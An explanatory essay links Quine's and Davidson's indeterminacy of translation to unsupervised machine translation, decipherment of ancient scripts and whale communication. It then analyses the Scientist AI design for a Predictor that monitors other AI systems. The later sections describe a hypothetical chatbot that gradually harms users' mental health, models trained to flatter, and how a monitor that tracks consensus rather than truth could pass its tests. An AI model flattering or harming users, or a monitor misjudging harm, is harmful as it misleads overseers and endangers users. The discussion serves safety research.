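The table shows how often the program's first choice was correct when it translated 1,500 English words. The last column gives the results for a similar method that started with a dictionary of 5,000 words.

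| English to | No dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

### Translating back and forth

A dictionary isn't enough to translate sentences. When Conneau and colleagues translated Esperanto word by word, "mi", which means "I", came out as "sorry".

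Two groups went further at about the same time: Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, and Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*. Their programs learned partly by repairing sentences the researchers had deliberately damaged, which taught the programs what normal sentences look like in each language.

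Artetxe's group combined this with back-translation. A rough first program turns a real English sentence into bad French, and a second program learns to turn the bad French back into the original sentence. Because its target sentences are real English, the second program learns to write good English even from garbled input. It can then translate real French sentences into English, which gives the first program better examples to learn from.

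Researchers usually measure the results by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. In 2017, Artetxe and colleagues scored 15.6 from French to English. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reported 28.1 on a standard English–French test. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) reported 22.5 from English to German. That was half a point more than the winning system in a 2014 competition, which was trained on sentences paired with their translations.

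Translating back and forth can't detect every mistake. If one program always turns "Monday" into the French for "Tuesday", and the other always turns it back into "Monday", sentences about Monday come back unchanged. Quine thought translators could always compensate for one change in a translation manual by making another, and this is a simple case. The programs avoid such swaps only if the first alignment was roughly right or if the swapped sentences look odd in French.

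### Finnish and medical leaflets

The early successes mostly involved similar languages and similar texts. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested Conneau's method on other languages. They also tried giving the program a small hint by starting from words spelled the same in both languages.

| Languages | No hint | With identical words |
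|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English to Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English to Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English to Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English to Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English to Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English to Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian to Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

More text did not help with Finnish, where the program still scored zero after processing 1.7 billion words. Li, Luo and colleagues report in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) that such methods also scored zero on many other distant language pairs, such as English and Japanese.

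English and Finnish do have useful structure in common. Given words spelled the same in both languages as a hint, the program found a rotation that translated 28 per cent of the English words correctly into Finnish, so a fairly good rotation existed and the program had failed to find it without the hint. Søgaard and colleagues also raised the Finnish score to 15 per cent without any hint by using 40 numbers per word instead of 300. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the failures to the first rough alignment, which has to reach a certain quality before the program can improve it and often doesn't for distant languages.

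Differences in subject matter were just as damaging. Søgaard and colleagues used parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. Translation from English to Spanish worked well when the texts in both languages were of the same kind, but accuracy was close to zero when they were not. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, found that sentence translation also got rapidly worse when the texts came from different sources. They got very poor results for a language pair with few translated texts, the kind the method was meant to help.

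The method also failed when Søgaard and colleagues made the English and Spanish clouds with different algorithms. Accuracy for the same two languages fell from 82 per cent to zero. Davidson thought a child could learn words from a teacher only if the two of them naturally grouped things in much the same way, and the programs seem to need something similar.

These results support a limited version of the claim that a shared world makes translation possible. When people live in similar ways and write about similar things, their texts share enough structure to determine which words in one language correspond to which in the other. When the texts are about different things, a program may not find that structure.

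### Where the method stands now

Much translation research has since moved to large language models, which learn from text in many languages at once. Their success doesn't cleanly test whether translation is possible without parallel texts, because their training text can contain them. In 2023 Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster found that the training text of Google's PaLM happened to contain more than 30 million translation pairs, covering at least 44 languages.

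Researchers often find a few translations useful for languages with little text. *Edeflip* (2025), a study of English and Yoruba, adapted Conneau's method but replaced its second step, the search for a first rough rotation, with a dictionary made by people. The paper's stated reason is that the search requires a lot of computation.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of matching clouds by shape to embeddings of whole passages. Each language model places these embeddings in its own coordinates. The researchers trained a program to translate from one model's coordinates into another's, using a million passages from each side with no passage in common. They then tested whether each translated embedding was closer to the right passage's embedding than to thousands of others, or hundreds in the case of tweets.

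| Test | Correct, from the worst pair of models to the best |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–100% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0–72% |

Some of the models were built on the same base and already had similar coordinates. For models with different bases, the best result on medical records was 60 per cent. Accuracy also depended on the amount of text. For one pair of models, it was 92 per cent with a million passages from each side, but 1 per cent when one side had only 10,000.

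Jha and colleagues take their results as evidence that models of text converge on a universal structure. But the models had all learned from human writing, so we can learn little from the results about whether a mind with a very different history would share that structure.

### Two ancient scripts

Decipherers have much less text than this, so they rely more on knowledge of other languages. Ugaritic is an ancient language of the Syrian coast, closely related to Hebrew. People in Crete and mainland Greece wrote an early form of Greek in the Linear B script from about 1450 BC. Scholars have read both for decades, so researchers can check a program's answers.

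In 2010 Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight wrote the first program to decipher Ugaritic. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, improved on its score and also tried Linear B. Their program looks for cognates, words in two languages that come from the same older word. It makes tentative word matches, uses them to learn which signs correspond to which letters, and then uses those correspondences to improve the matches.

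| Script | Program | Help from a known language | Cognates matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic | Snyder, Barzilay and Knight | Hebrew words, already divided into their meaningful parts | 60.4% |
| Ugaritic | Luo and colleagues | Hebrew words | 65.9% |
| Linear B | Luo and colleagues | 455 Greek names of people, gods and places | 67.3% |
| Linear B | Luo and colleagues | The Greek match for every word, in no order | 84.7% |

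Luo and colleagues also built some knowledge of how languages change into the program, such as that cognates usually keep their sounds in the same order and that each word usually has only one match. Accuracy on Ugaritic fell to zero when they removed the part that favoured keeping the order, and to 8.6 per cent when they removed the part that paired words one to one.

Being told which language to compare helped most. Michael Ventris, who deciphered Linear B in 1952, had long expected its language to be related to Etruscan and was surprised to find Greek. Many signs in Linear A, an older Cretan script, resemble signs in Linear B, so scholars can guess how they sounded. But scholars know of no related language, and after more than a century of attempts, no one can read the script.

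These programs are therefore more like the linguist Fodor and Lepore described, who succeeds because she already knows a lot about human languages. They are very different from Quine's linguist, who had no related language to use.

### Sharks, salmon and herring

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when translation could work even between speakers with very different lives. Whales don't talk about smartphones, so a collection of whale messages would not have the same shape as a collection of English ones. Their theory instead uses a prior, which gives each possible English translation a probability according to how plausible it is as a message. Given messages *x₁* to *xₘ*, the program chooses the translator *f* that makes this product as large as possible:

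*prior(f(x₁)) × prior(f(x₂)) × … × prior(f(xₘ))*

The prior plays the role of the principle of charity, because it rules out translations that would make the speakers talk nonsense. A language model could supply this prior. GPT-3 assigned over a thousand times more probability to a calf having nursed from its mother than from its father. Describing the speakers' circumstances to the model first would bring the prior closer to the principle of humanity, since it would then favour what someone in the speakers' position might say.

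One mistranslated word can make a whole text less likely. In one example, a whale says it has just come back from the reef and then mentions the many sea turtles at the reef. GPT-3 gave this text a probability of about 10⁻²². Changing the first "reef" to "ocean basin", along with another small change, lowered the probability to about 10⁻²⁶. Changing the second "reef" as well made the story consistent but raised the probability only to 10⁻²⁵, presumably because turtles don't live at the bottom of the ocean.

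A second example shows how facts can identify words. An English speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids, which are tiny crustaceans. She finds three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". If she guesses that the first word means "eat" and that the eater comes next, she can match the three Welsh animals with the four English ones in 24 ways. Only one of these makes all three sentences match what she knows. "Siarc" must be the shark, because sharks are the only animals she knows to eat their own kind, so "eog" is the salmon and "bennog" the herring.

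Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general result for languages like this, in which every sentence connects two things. Suppose the speakers talk about *r* things and English describes *n*, with about *d* facts about each. Let *α* measure how far the two sets of facts agree, from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the number of sentences the program has. Then, with high probability, the share of sentences it gets wrong is at most a constant times:

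*log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)*

More text shrinks the second part but not the first. The first part allows for things whose places in the web of facts are so similar that no amount of text is enough to tell them apart. It shrinks when there are more facts about each thing, so richer languages are easier to translate. If the agreement *α* is halved, we need four times as many facts per thing to keep the first part the same.

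Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a correct translation exists. They imagine a mermaid who is fluent in English and in the language of the whales, and they count a translation as wrong if it differs from hers. Quine would ask what makes the mermaid's translations correct. Their theorem doesn't address that question, because it concerns how closely a program can match her.

The prior also has the weakness of charity when speakers share a mistake. Suppose the Welsh sentences had been these:

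| Sentence | If "siarc" means shark and "eog" means salmon | If "siarc" means salmon and "eog" means shark |
|---|---|---|
| "Bwytaodd eog eog" | Salmon eat salmon | Sharks eat sharks |
| "Bwytaodd eog siarc" | Salmon eat sharks | Sharks eat salmon |
| "Bwytaodd siarc bennog" | Sharks eat herring | Salmon eat herring |

The writers may use the two words the other way round, or they may have strange beliefs about fish. A program given only the four English facts would choose the last column, as Davidson's interpreter might with no other evidence. Further text in which an "eog" leaps up rivers would help, but only if the writers were right about that.

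Goldwasser and colleagues raise a related worry, that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Translations that statistically resemble plausible English can be good for making predictions even if they are wrong. Similarly, a program can predict what Leo will do without identifying what he wants.

### Whales and elephants

Goldwasser's group wrote the theory for Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, but they tested it only on artificial languages. In one test, the program had to match nine things with ten.

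Sperm whales communicate with short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and her colleagues in the project analysed 8,719 codas and found that the whales combine 18 rhythms with 5 tempos and make further small variations. This suggests a richer system than biologists had thought, which is encouraging if richer languages are easier to translate. But the researchers didn't work out what any coda means. There is also little data compared with the roughly 363 million words behind the Spanish embeddings that Søgaard and colleagues used.

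Other researchers have tested what animals' calls mean by playing them back and watching how the animals react. In 2024 Michael Pardo and his colleagues reported that African elephants seem to address one another with something like names. They played recordings to 17 wild elephants, who reacted more strongly to calls originally addressed to them than to calls the same caller had addressed to others. Playing calls back is closer to what Quine's linguist does when she says "Gavagai" and waits for an answer, and it gives researchers evidence that recordings alone could not provide.

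### Rabbit parts and false beliefs

None of these programs could determine whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. If the meanings of other words differed to compensate, as Quine thought they could, people would use "gavagai" in the same sentences either way. Its embedding would be in the same place, and a program would pair it with "rabbit". The researchers would mark this as correct, because they check the answers against dictionaries made by people who had to choose between the same two meanings.

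A program that assumes a translator should be simple can't show that Quine was wrong to deny that simplicity is evidence of meaning. The programs may still show how little choice of translation remains once we require a simple translator. Conneau's method allows only rotations, and one rotation works very well for English and Spanish.

The programs also leave out the attitude Davidson started from, holding a sentence true. Their texts include speeches, jokes and quotations, and nothing marks which sentences the writers believed. A program might correctly translate an old medical book that recommends bleeding for pneumonia, but we couldn't infer from its success whether bleeding works or whether the author thought it did.

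A program for analysing arguments comes closer to Davidson's problem, because the analysis involves working out what a writer is committed to. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, took their method partly from radical interpretation. They translate each sentence of an argument into formal logic and use a computer to check whether the conclusion follows. Among the translations that make each argument valid, they prefer those on which it supports or attacks other arguments as its author intended. They then revise the translations and repeat these steps. People have guided the process so far, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think a computer could do much more of the work.

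Suppose someone argues, "Whales live in water, so whales aren't mammals." The argument is valid if we add "No mammals live in water." Fuenmayor and Benzmüller distinguish rules about what words mean from claims about the world, and they use the added sentence to show that which one it is can depend on how we want to use the words. If it is a rule, the speaker uses "mammal" in an unusual way and may have no false beliefs about whales, but if it is a claim, he is wrong about them. A computer can confirm that the argument is valid either way, so someone still has to decide whether he has made a mistake.

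## How do AI designs that infer truth from assertions deal with this?

A program could translate an old medical book perfectly without learning whether bleeding cures pneumonia. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit started by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system that could estimate whether such claims are true from what people have written. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI.

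The main part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 a probability of 0.05. Ordinary language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, then learn to give answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues worry that the first step can teach a system human drives and the second can teach it to flatter. They want a system that has no stake in its answers and could check what other AI systems are about to do. For these checks to work, the system must estimate whether an action would cause harm, not whether people would call it harmful.

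### Recording what people said

The design first turns every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the date and place of publication, without implying that what was said is true.

Most text falls into the second category. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put tweets there, and even the claims in scientific papers. "Bleeding cures pneumonia" is false, but "A doctor wrote in 1820 that bleeding cures pneumonia" may well be true, so a program can learn from the second sentence without accepting the first. The same method works for "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, since the program can still learn that somebody said it.

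The program starts with less information than Davidson's interpreter, who already knew which sentences a speaker held true. A communication act records only the words, so the program also has to work out whether the speaker meant them.

It is not always clear which category a source belongs in. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". People concluded both from many measurements, rather than by direct measurement or proof, so somebody has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to count as verified facts. The paper doesn't give a procedure for this. It lists requirements for converting sources but doesn't provide a completed algorithm.

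### The Flat Earth Society

One record in the paper reports a 2025 claim from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². This would explain why a dropped cup hits the floor, but the record establishes only that the society made the claim.

When the program tries to explain why somebody asserted a claim *x*, it must include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations. This is a latent truth variable, an unobserved variable in a statistical model that is meant to represent whether a claim is true. A component called the Explainer proposes it along with other explanations, such as that the society's members share a false belief. The Predictor then gives each a probability.

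Without this requirement, a program could become very good at predicting what people say and never estimate whether any of it is true. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the requirement forces the system to assign a probability even on subjects where the only data are people's statements. He thinks this describes most of the subjects we would like to ask about, including history, psychology and what people actually want.

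The probabilities are meant to approach a Bayesian posterior:

*P(y | x, D) = the probability of y, given the context x and all the records D*

To calculate it, we would start with a probability for every possible account of how the world works, giving shorter accounts higher probabilities. We would then raise the probability of accounts that make the records likely and lower the rest. Nobody could do this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate the result.

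The Flat Earth claim should end up with a negligible probability because it conflicts with so much other data. Bengio added that even if many people said the Earth is flat, the system need not believe it, because a better explanation might be that they belong to a group that shares a false belief.

### Which label means "true"?

A small model shows what the program can learn from assertions alone. Suppose it studies thousands of claims, each true with probability 1/2. Three people consider each claim separately, and each asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The program sees who asserted what, but not which claims are true.

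It can still discover that there are two groups of claims, one that people usually assert and one that they usually don't. It can even estimate the figures 0.9 and 0.2 from how often the three people agree. For example, the probability that all three assert a claim is:

*½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.3685*

Now swap the labels, so that the program calls the first group "false" and the second group "true". On this account, people assert false claims with probability 0.9 and true ones with probability 0.2. The probability that all three assert a claim is:

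*½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.9³ = 0.3685*

The two accounts also make the same predictions about every other pattern of assertions, however many people and claims there are. More assertions would give the program better estimates of the two rates but would not help it decide which group to call true. This is a statistical version of the reversed theory of the herdsman's language.

Computing the Bayesian posterior perfectly would not solve the problem. If the two accounts start out equally probable, they stay equally probable. When one person asserts a new claim, the probability that it is true is 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent, under the intended account and 18 per cent under the swapped account. The average is 50 per cent, so the program would learn nothing from the assertion about whether the claim is true.

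### Adding measurements

Factual observations can break the tie. Suppose someone asserts that a bridge is 90 metres long, and a measurement confirms it. A true claim had a 0.9 probability of being asserted under the intended account and 0.2 under the swapped one, so this case favours the intended labels by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. Three such cases favour them by 4.5³, or about 91 to 1.

| What the program has | Odds on the intended labels | Probability that a newly asserted claim is true |
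|---|---|---|
| Assertions only | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One asserted claim measured to be true | 4.5 to 1 | 70% |
| Three asserted claims measured to be true | 91 to 1 | 81% |
| Assertions only, but a prior of 19 to 1 that people favour the truth | 19 to 1 | 79% |
| The correct labels | – | 82% |

An asserted claim that turns out to be false favours the swapped labels, also by 4.5 to 1. But if people do assert claims at these rates, only 2 in 11 asserted claims are false, so after enough measurements the evidence will almost certainly favour the intended labels.

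In the fourth row, the program uses a prior on reliability instead of measurements. It starts with odds of 19 to 1 that people are more likely to assert what is true than what is false. This prior is a numerical version of the principle of charity. It works almost as well as three measurements, but assertions can never correct it. Even if people usually said the opposite of the truth, the odds would still be 19 to 1 after a million statements.

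Measurements have a different limitation. They show how reliable people are about bridges, but the program may need to work out how reliable they are about motives. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent probability to the possibility that the labels for motives are unrelated to the labels for bridges and equally likely to be either way round. Then, however many bridges people measure, it can't assign more than a 95 per cent probability to having the labels for motives right.

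### What "and" adds to "not"

Logical links between claims can also help, but not all of them do. Suppose the program includes the rule that exactly one of "The ferry is running" and "The ferry is not running" is true. If it swaps the labels "true" and "false", exactly one claim is still labeled true, so the rule doesn't help determine which labeling is right.

"And" is more useful because "*A* and *B*" is true in only one of the four combinations of truth and falsity for *A* and *B*. Suppose one person asserts "The bridge is open", but nobody asserts "The ferry is running" or "The bridge is open and the ferry is running". To keep the calculation simple, assume that one person considers each sentence and that the two simple claims are independent.

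| Bridge open? | Ferry running? | Both? | Probability of these responses, intended labels | Probability of these responses, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.009 | 0.128 |
| true | false | false | 0.576 | 0.002 |
| false | true | false | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| false | false | false | 0.128 | 0.009 |
| **Average** | | | **0.182** | **0.053** |

The responses favour the intended labels by about 3.5 to 1, although nobody has measured anything. Ten separate examples with this pattern would favour them by about 240,000 to 1. Other patterns are less helpful, and some favour the swapped labels. For instance, if people assert all three sentences, their responses slightly favour the swapped labels. But over many examples, the responses should favour the intended labels.

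This depends on the program taking "and" to mean *and*. If it can read the word as "or" whenever it swaps the labels, the two accounts fit equally well again. Bengio and colleagues define the language people use to question the Predictor so that it includes "not" and "and" with their usual meanings. That gives their program an advantage over Quine's linguist, who had to find these words by asking questions. However, the sources are in ordinary English, so the program still has to learn that "The bridge is open and the ferry is running" is true exactly when both of its parts are.

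### Where the design relies on charity

Bengio and colleagues don't use the term "principle of charity", but they make several assumptions that do similar work.

These designs assume that the best explanations of what people say will usually include facts about the world, because "human beliefs are generally caused by states of the world" and these beliefs affect what people say. A single fact about a chemical compound could explain statements about it by hundreds of authors, while a program that used only communication acts would have to explain each author's statements separately.

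This assumption is close to Davidson's principle of correspondence, but it leaves out the claim that speakers are mostly right. A boulder caused the herdsman to believe he was looking at a goat, and patients who recovered after bleeding caused doctors to believe that bleeding works. In the model with the swapped labels, facts also affect what people say, since people are much more likely to assert a claim if it is false. So the assumption is a reason to include "*x* is true" among the explanations, but it doesn't show that people tend to say *x* when *x* is true.

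It also matters whether people made their mistakes independently. In the model, ten people who reach the same view independently raise the odds that a claim is true by a factor of 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. If nine of them copied the tenth, the factor is only 4.5. The dates and sources in the records may help the program tell these cases apart. For the Flat Earth Society's claims, it also has plenty of other evidence. It would have had much less with an eighteenth-century medical library, where most books recommended bleeding and nobody had yet counted the patients who died. Bengio and colleagues accept that an honest posterior can be wrong when there is too little data.

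Another assumption is that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically exclude it. The Predictor need not find the intended reading, as long as it gives that reading some weight. In the model with assertions only, an answer of 50 per cent would meet the requirement.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if a statement about harm has several interpretations, the probability the system gives should move away from 0 and 1, and the system would then probably reject the request. This is a sensible way to deal with indeterminacy because the system can act cautiously without anyone deciding which reading is correct. But a system that rejected every ambiguous request would not be very useful. The network also has to keep considering several readings, and it might settle on one. In the experiment that tried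 to learn simulated agents' biases and rewards together, a network predicted actions well but contained almost no useful information about the rewards.

Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by pointing out that existing language models handle language well. They concede that this doesn't guarantee that "*x* is true" means what it should inside their system.

### Does a wrong meaning take longer to describe?

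Their main reason for expecting the right meanings is compression. The words "The Earth is flat" describe both the content of what the society says and the latent variable for whether it is so, so a program can save space by using one representation for both. If the latent variable meant something else, the program would need a longer description of how the variable relates to what people say. Since the prior favours short descriptions, the deviant meaning would have to explain the data better to make up for the extra length. Lewis's preference for natural meanings works in a similar way.

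The argument gives only a weak reason to reject swapping all the labels. "People usually say *x* when *x*" is just one word shorter than "People usually say *x* when not *x*", and the program needs to state the rule only once. If the extra word added three binary digits, the intended rule would start with an advantage of 8 to 1, which is less than two measured claims provide.

The argument is much stronger against swapping labels for only some subjects. "People usually say *x* when *x*, except about motives, where they usually say *x* when not *x*" needs an extra clause. If that clause added 20 binary digits, the rule would start out about a million times less probable than the rule without an exception. Assertions about motives could not make up the difference, because both rules fit them equally well. The program therefore needs both measurements, which can show that people generally favour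 the truth about bridges, and compression, which gives a reason to expect the same about motives.

Sometimes an exception is correct. People who say they took a job because they love the work may have taken it for the money. A program that never allowed exceptions would accept all their claims as true. If a program that allowed them also had records of how people responded to offers of better-paid jobs, the exception might explain enough to justify its extra length. But then the program has to infer what people want from how they behave, which brings back the problem of Leo and his phone.

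Length also depends on the language we use to measure it. The design allows accounts of the world in English, mathematics and computer code. English has a basic word for green but has to define "grue" in terms of green, blue and a date, so our usual groupings have an advantage. But "The emerald is green" is a short description of a green emerald only for a system that already understands English as we do. If the program has to learn English from the same data, the length of everything it learns about English should count too. This problem isn't fatal, because one way of reading English serves for billions of records, so its length is spread over all of them. But we still can't assume the ordinary meanings when we make the argument.

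Compression also protects less against a wrong meaning that is as short as the right one. One such meaning is the consensus reading, in which the model's "*x* is true" tracks whether people generally believe *x*. This reading needs no list of exceptions.

### Does the tag fix the meaning?

One could object that marking some records as factual and others as communication acts doesn't give the program a meaning for the factual ones. In the mathematics, each statement is a variable with the value 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues explain that 1 means that what the statement asserts is true, but the program never receives that explanation. It has only the statement's role in a network of probabilities, and the swapped labels show that more than one meaning can fit the same role. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor approaches the posterior, but the posterior has the same problem if the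 data don't determine the labels.

These designs rely on the program having many kinds of data to check against one another. Take the claim that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. It appears in guidebooks and cookery books, in French and in Japanese. It follows from what physicists say about air pressure, it contradicts the claim that water boils at the same temperature everywhere, and climbers have taken thermometers up to check. A wrong meaning might fit the guidebooks, but it would also have to fit all the other data. Truth variables also limit one another. When two people contradict each other, the records of what they said can both be correct, but their claims can't both be true.

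This reply is convincing for boiling water, where people's statements can be checked against measurements and well-tested theories. It is weaker where there are only statements. Translating a claim into ten languages or collecting a hundred paraphrases only adds assertions that fit the swapped labels as well as the original assertions did. Even a large dataset needs to include different kinds of data.

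When asked after his 2025 talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments that they shouldn't, but he could not completely rule it out. He suggested checking the system's meanings against an ordinary language model's answers. This would catch a system that used words very strangely. But Bengio also says that an ordinary language model produces the answer a person would give, so a system whose "*x* is true" tracked people's opinions could easily pass.

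### How much would a drift in meaning matter?

Bengio and colleagues argue that most drift would be harmless. To cause serious harm, they say, the system would have to make many mistakes that all support the same harmful outcome, and training never rewards it for doing so. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The system checking the chatbot would have to misjudge roughly 100 important messages to each user. If each mistake had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

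The assumption of independence is crucial, though the paper says that the figure is only an illustration and that its theorem does not depend on it. Suppose the system took "This message will harm the user" to mean "Most people would call this message harmful". It could then judge gentle, flattering messages harmless every time, even if they slowly isolated someone. That one mistake about meaning would explain all 10,000 wrong judgments, so if the mistake had a probability of 0.01, the whole pattern would too. Shared mistakes were a problem for the interpreter of "wex" for the same reason.

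The designers acknowledge that a systematic change of meaning could lead to harm, but they expect such a change to be rare and to conflict with paraphrases and logical connections. Their theorem can't detect every case. It defines a Predictor as dangerous if the posterior gives its use too high a probability of harm. If the posterior assigned the wrong meaning to "harm", a Predictor that agreed with it perfectly could count as safe.

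The case for the design depends on its assumptions about meaning as well as its proofs. Bengio and colleagues say that their assumptions should be tested wherever possible, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The paper proposes tests but reports no results. Researchers could compare the system's answers to "*x* is true" and "somebody said *x*", check that paraphrases and translations of a sentence get the same probability, and see whether the system detects contradictions.

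These tests would detect a system that used its words inconsistently, but a system that was consistently wrong could pass many of them, just as the reversed theory of the herdsman's language would pass a test that involved only "not".

The paper also proposes testing the factual form on kinds of statement that the system has met mostly as communication acts. For instance, researchers could remove every measurement of river lengths from the data, leave in what people have written about rivers, and compare the system's answers with the measurements. They would learn most from rivers that people are usually wrong about. But they could not test answers about motives this way, because they would have no measurements to use.

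## Is the indeterminacy an obstacle in practice, or only in principle?

Some rival interpretations could never lead anyone to a wrong answer. For example, an interpreter could permute the referents of all a robot's words, so that "Flo" refers to the owl, and every sentence would still be true in the same circumstances. A robot told to fetch Flo would still bring the right animal. Philosophers may still want to know what "Flo" refers to, but people who question a machine in whole sentences don't need to.

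An interpretation can cause trouble only if it changes which sentences are true. How much trouble it causes depends on how often it does so and whether anyone can tell.

| How the system interprets its words | When its answers change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted referents | Never | Nobody, but nothing goes wrong |
| "True" and "false" swapped everywhere | Always | Anyone who checks a few answers |
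| "Green" means grue | For things nobody examines before 2100 | People who examine them later |
| "True" and "false" swapped for motives only | On every question about motives | Perhaps nobody |
| "*x* is true" means that people generally believe *x* | Wherever most people are wrong | Anyone who can measure *x* |

The consensus reading, in the last row, is the most worrying. A program that learns mostly from what people say could easily acquire it, and its answers would usually be right. They would be wrong only where people are generally wrong, which is also where a more accurate system would be most useful.

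*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar contrast that the AI researcher Paul Christiano and his colleagues drew in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what a model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answer whenever the judge is right.

### Fifty checks

Suppose consensus and truth agree on 98 per cent of the claims that somebody could measure. Only the other 2 per cent can separate the two readings, so people who check measurable claims at random will need an average of 50 checks (1/0.02) to find one that does. The chance that 50 checks include none is 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰), and people would need 149 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

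An overall accuracy score can even favour the wrong system. Compare one that always reports the consensus with one that estimates the truth but makes a random mistake 3 per cent of the time:

| | Correct on 1,000 measured claims | Correct on the 20 where most people are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the consensus | 980 | 0 |
| Estimates the truth | about 970 | about 19 |

The difference is obvious to anyone who looks at the right 20 claims. A training set with a million measurements would contain about 20,000 claims like these, so working out the consensus reading should be manageable wherever people can measure things.

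This assumes that the records treated as measurements really are measurements. If whoever prepares the data also records widely accepted conclusions as facts, those records will fit both readings. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related worry that a program trained on human labels may learn the labellers' choices and not what a model knows. Measurements can also be wrong. If 1 per cent are, about a third of the apparent conflicts between measurement and consensus will be measuring errors.

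When nobody can measure whether a claim is true, checking it cannot distinguish between the competing readings. Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things nobody can observe directly, and they say their design is not guaranteed to reach moral truth. One could add questions such as whether a lobster feels pain, whether a dead king wanted the war he started, and what would have happened if a parliament had rejected a law.

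The figure of 98 per cent is weak evidence about these subjects, because a community's errors can be concentrated in one field. Popular opinion may well be less reliable there, since people often discover shared mistakes by measuring something. The data would also lead a program to favour the consensus reading. If it has only people's statements, the single variable that best explains their agreement is what they commonly believe. Adding a second variable for the facts would improve its predictions only if something other than opinion depended on those facts.

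### What the tests can catch

The tests that Bengio and colleagues propose can each exclude some wrong meanings of "*x* is true".

Comparing "*x*" with "someone said *x*" would catch a system that treats every assertion as a fact, but a system with the consensus reading would pass. It would agree that a doctor in 1820 recommended bleeding for pneumonia and deny that bleeding works, because hardly anyone now thinks it does.

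Comparing "*x*" with "most people believe *x*" would be more revealing. Suppose surveys find that most parents in a country think sugar makes children hyperactive, although blinded trials have found no such effect. A system with the consensus reading would give both sentences a high probability. The comparison is useful even for claims nobody can test, because a survey can measure how many people believe them. If a system gives "The king wanted war" a probability of 0.4 and "Most people believe the king wanted war" a probability of 0.9, it does not have the consensus reading, although 0.4 might still be its estimate of what historians believe.

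Paraphrases and translations can reveal when a meaning depends on wording or on one community's opinions. Many South Koreans have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can kill you, and few English speakers have. A system that tracked the opinions of each language's speakers would give different answers in Korean and English about whether this is true, while one that tracked world opinion would give the same answer in both.

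Tests of entailment and contradiction are more powerful than they look, because majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose that 60 people in 100 believe the mayor knew about a leak, 60 believe she lied to the council, and only 35 believe both. A system that follows the majority would accept each claim and reject "She knew about the leak and she lied to the council". But this can happen only when opinion is divided. If fractions *a* and *b* of the people believe two claims, then:

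*fraction who believe both ≥ a + b − 1*

When 80 per cent of people believe each of two claims, at least 60 per cent believe both, so the majority's views on the claims and their conjunction are consistent. The test is therefore of little use on subjects where nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

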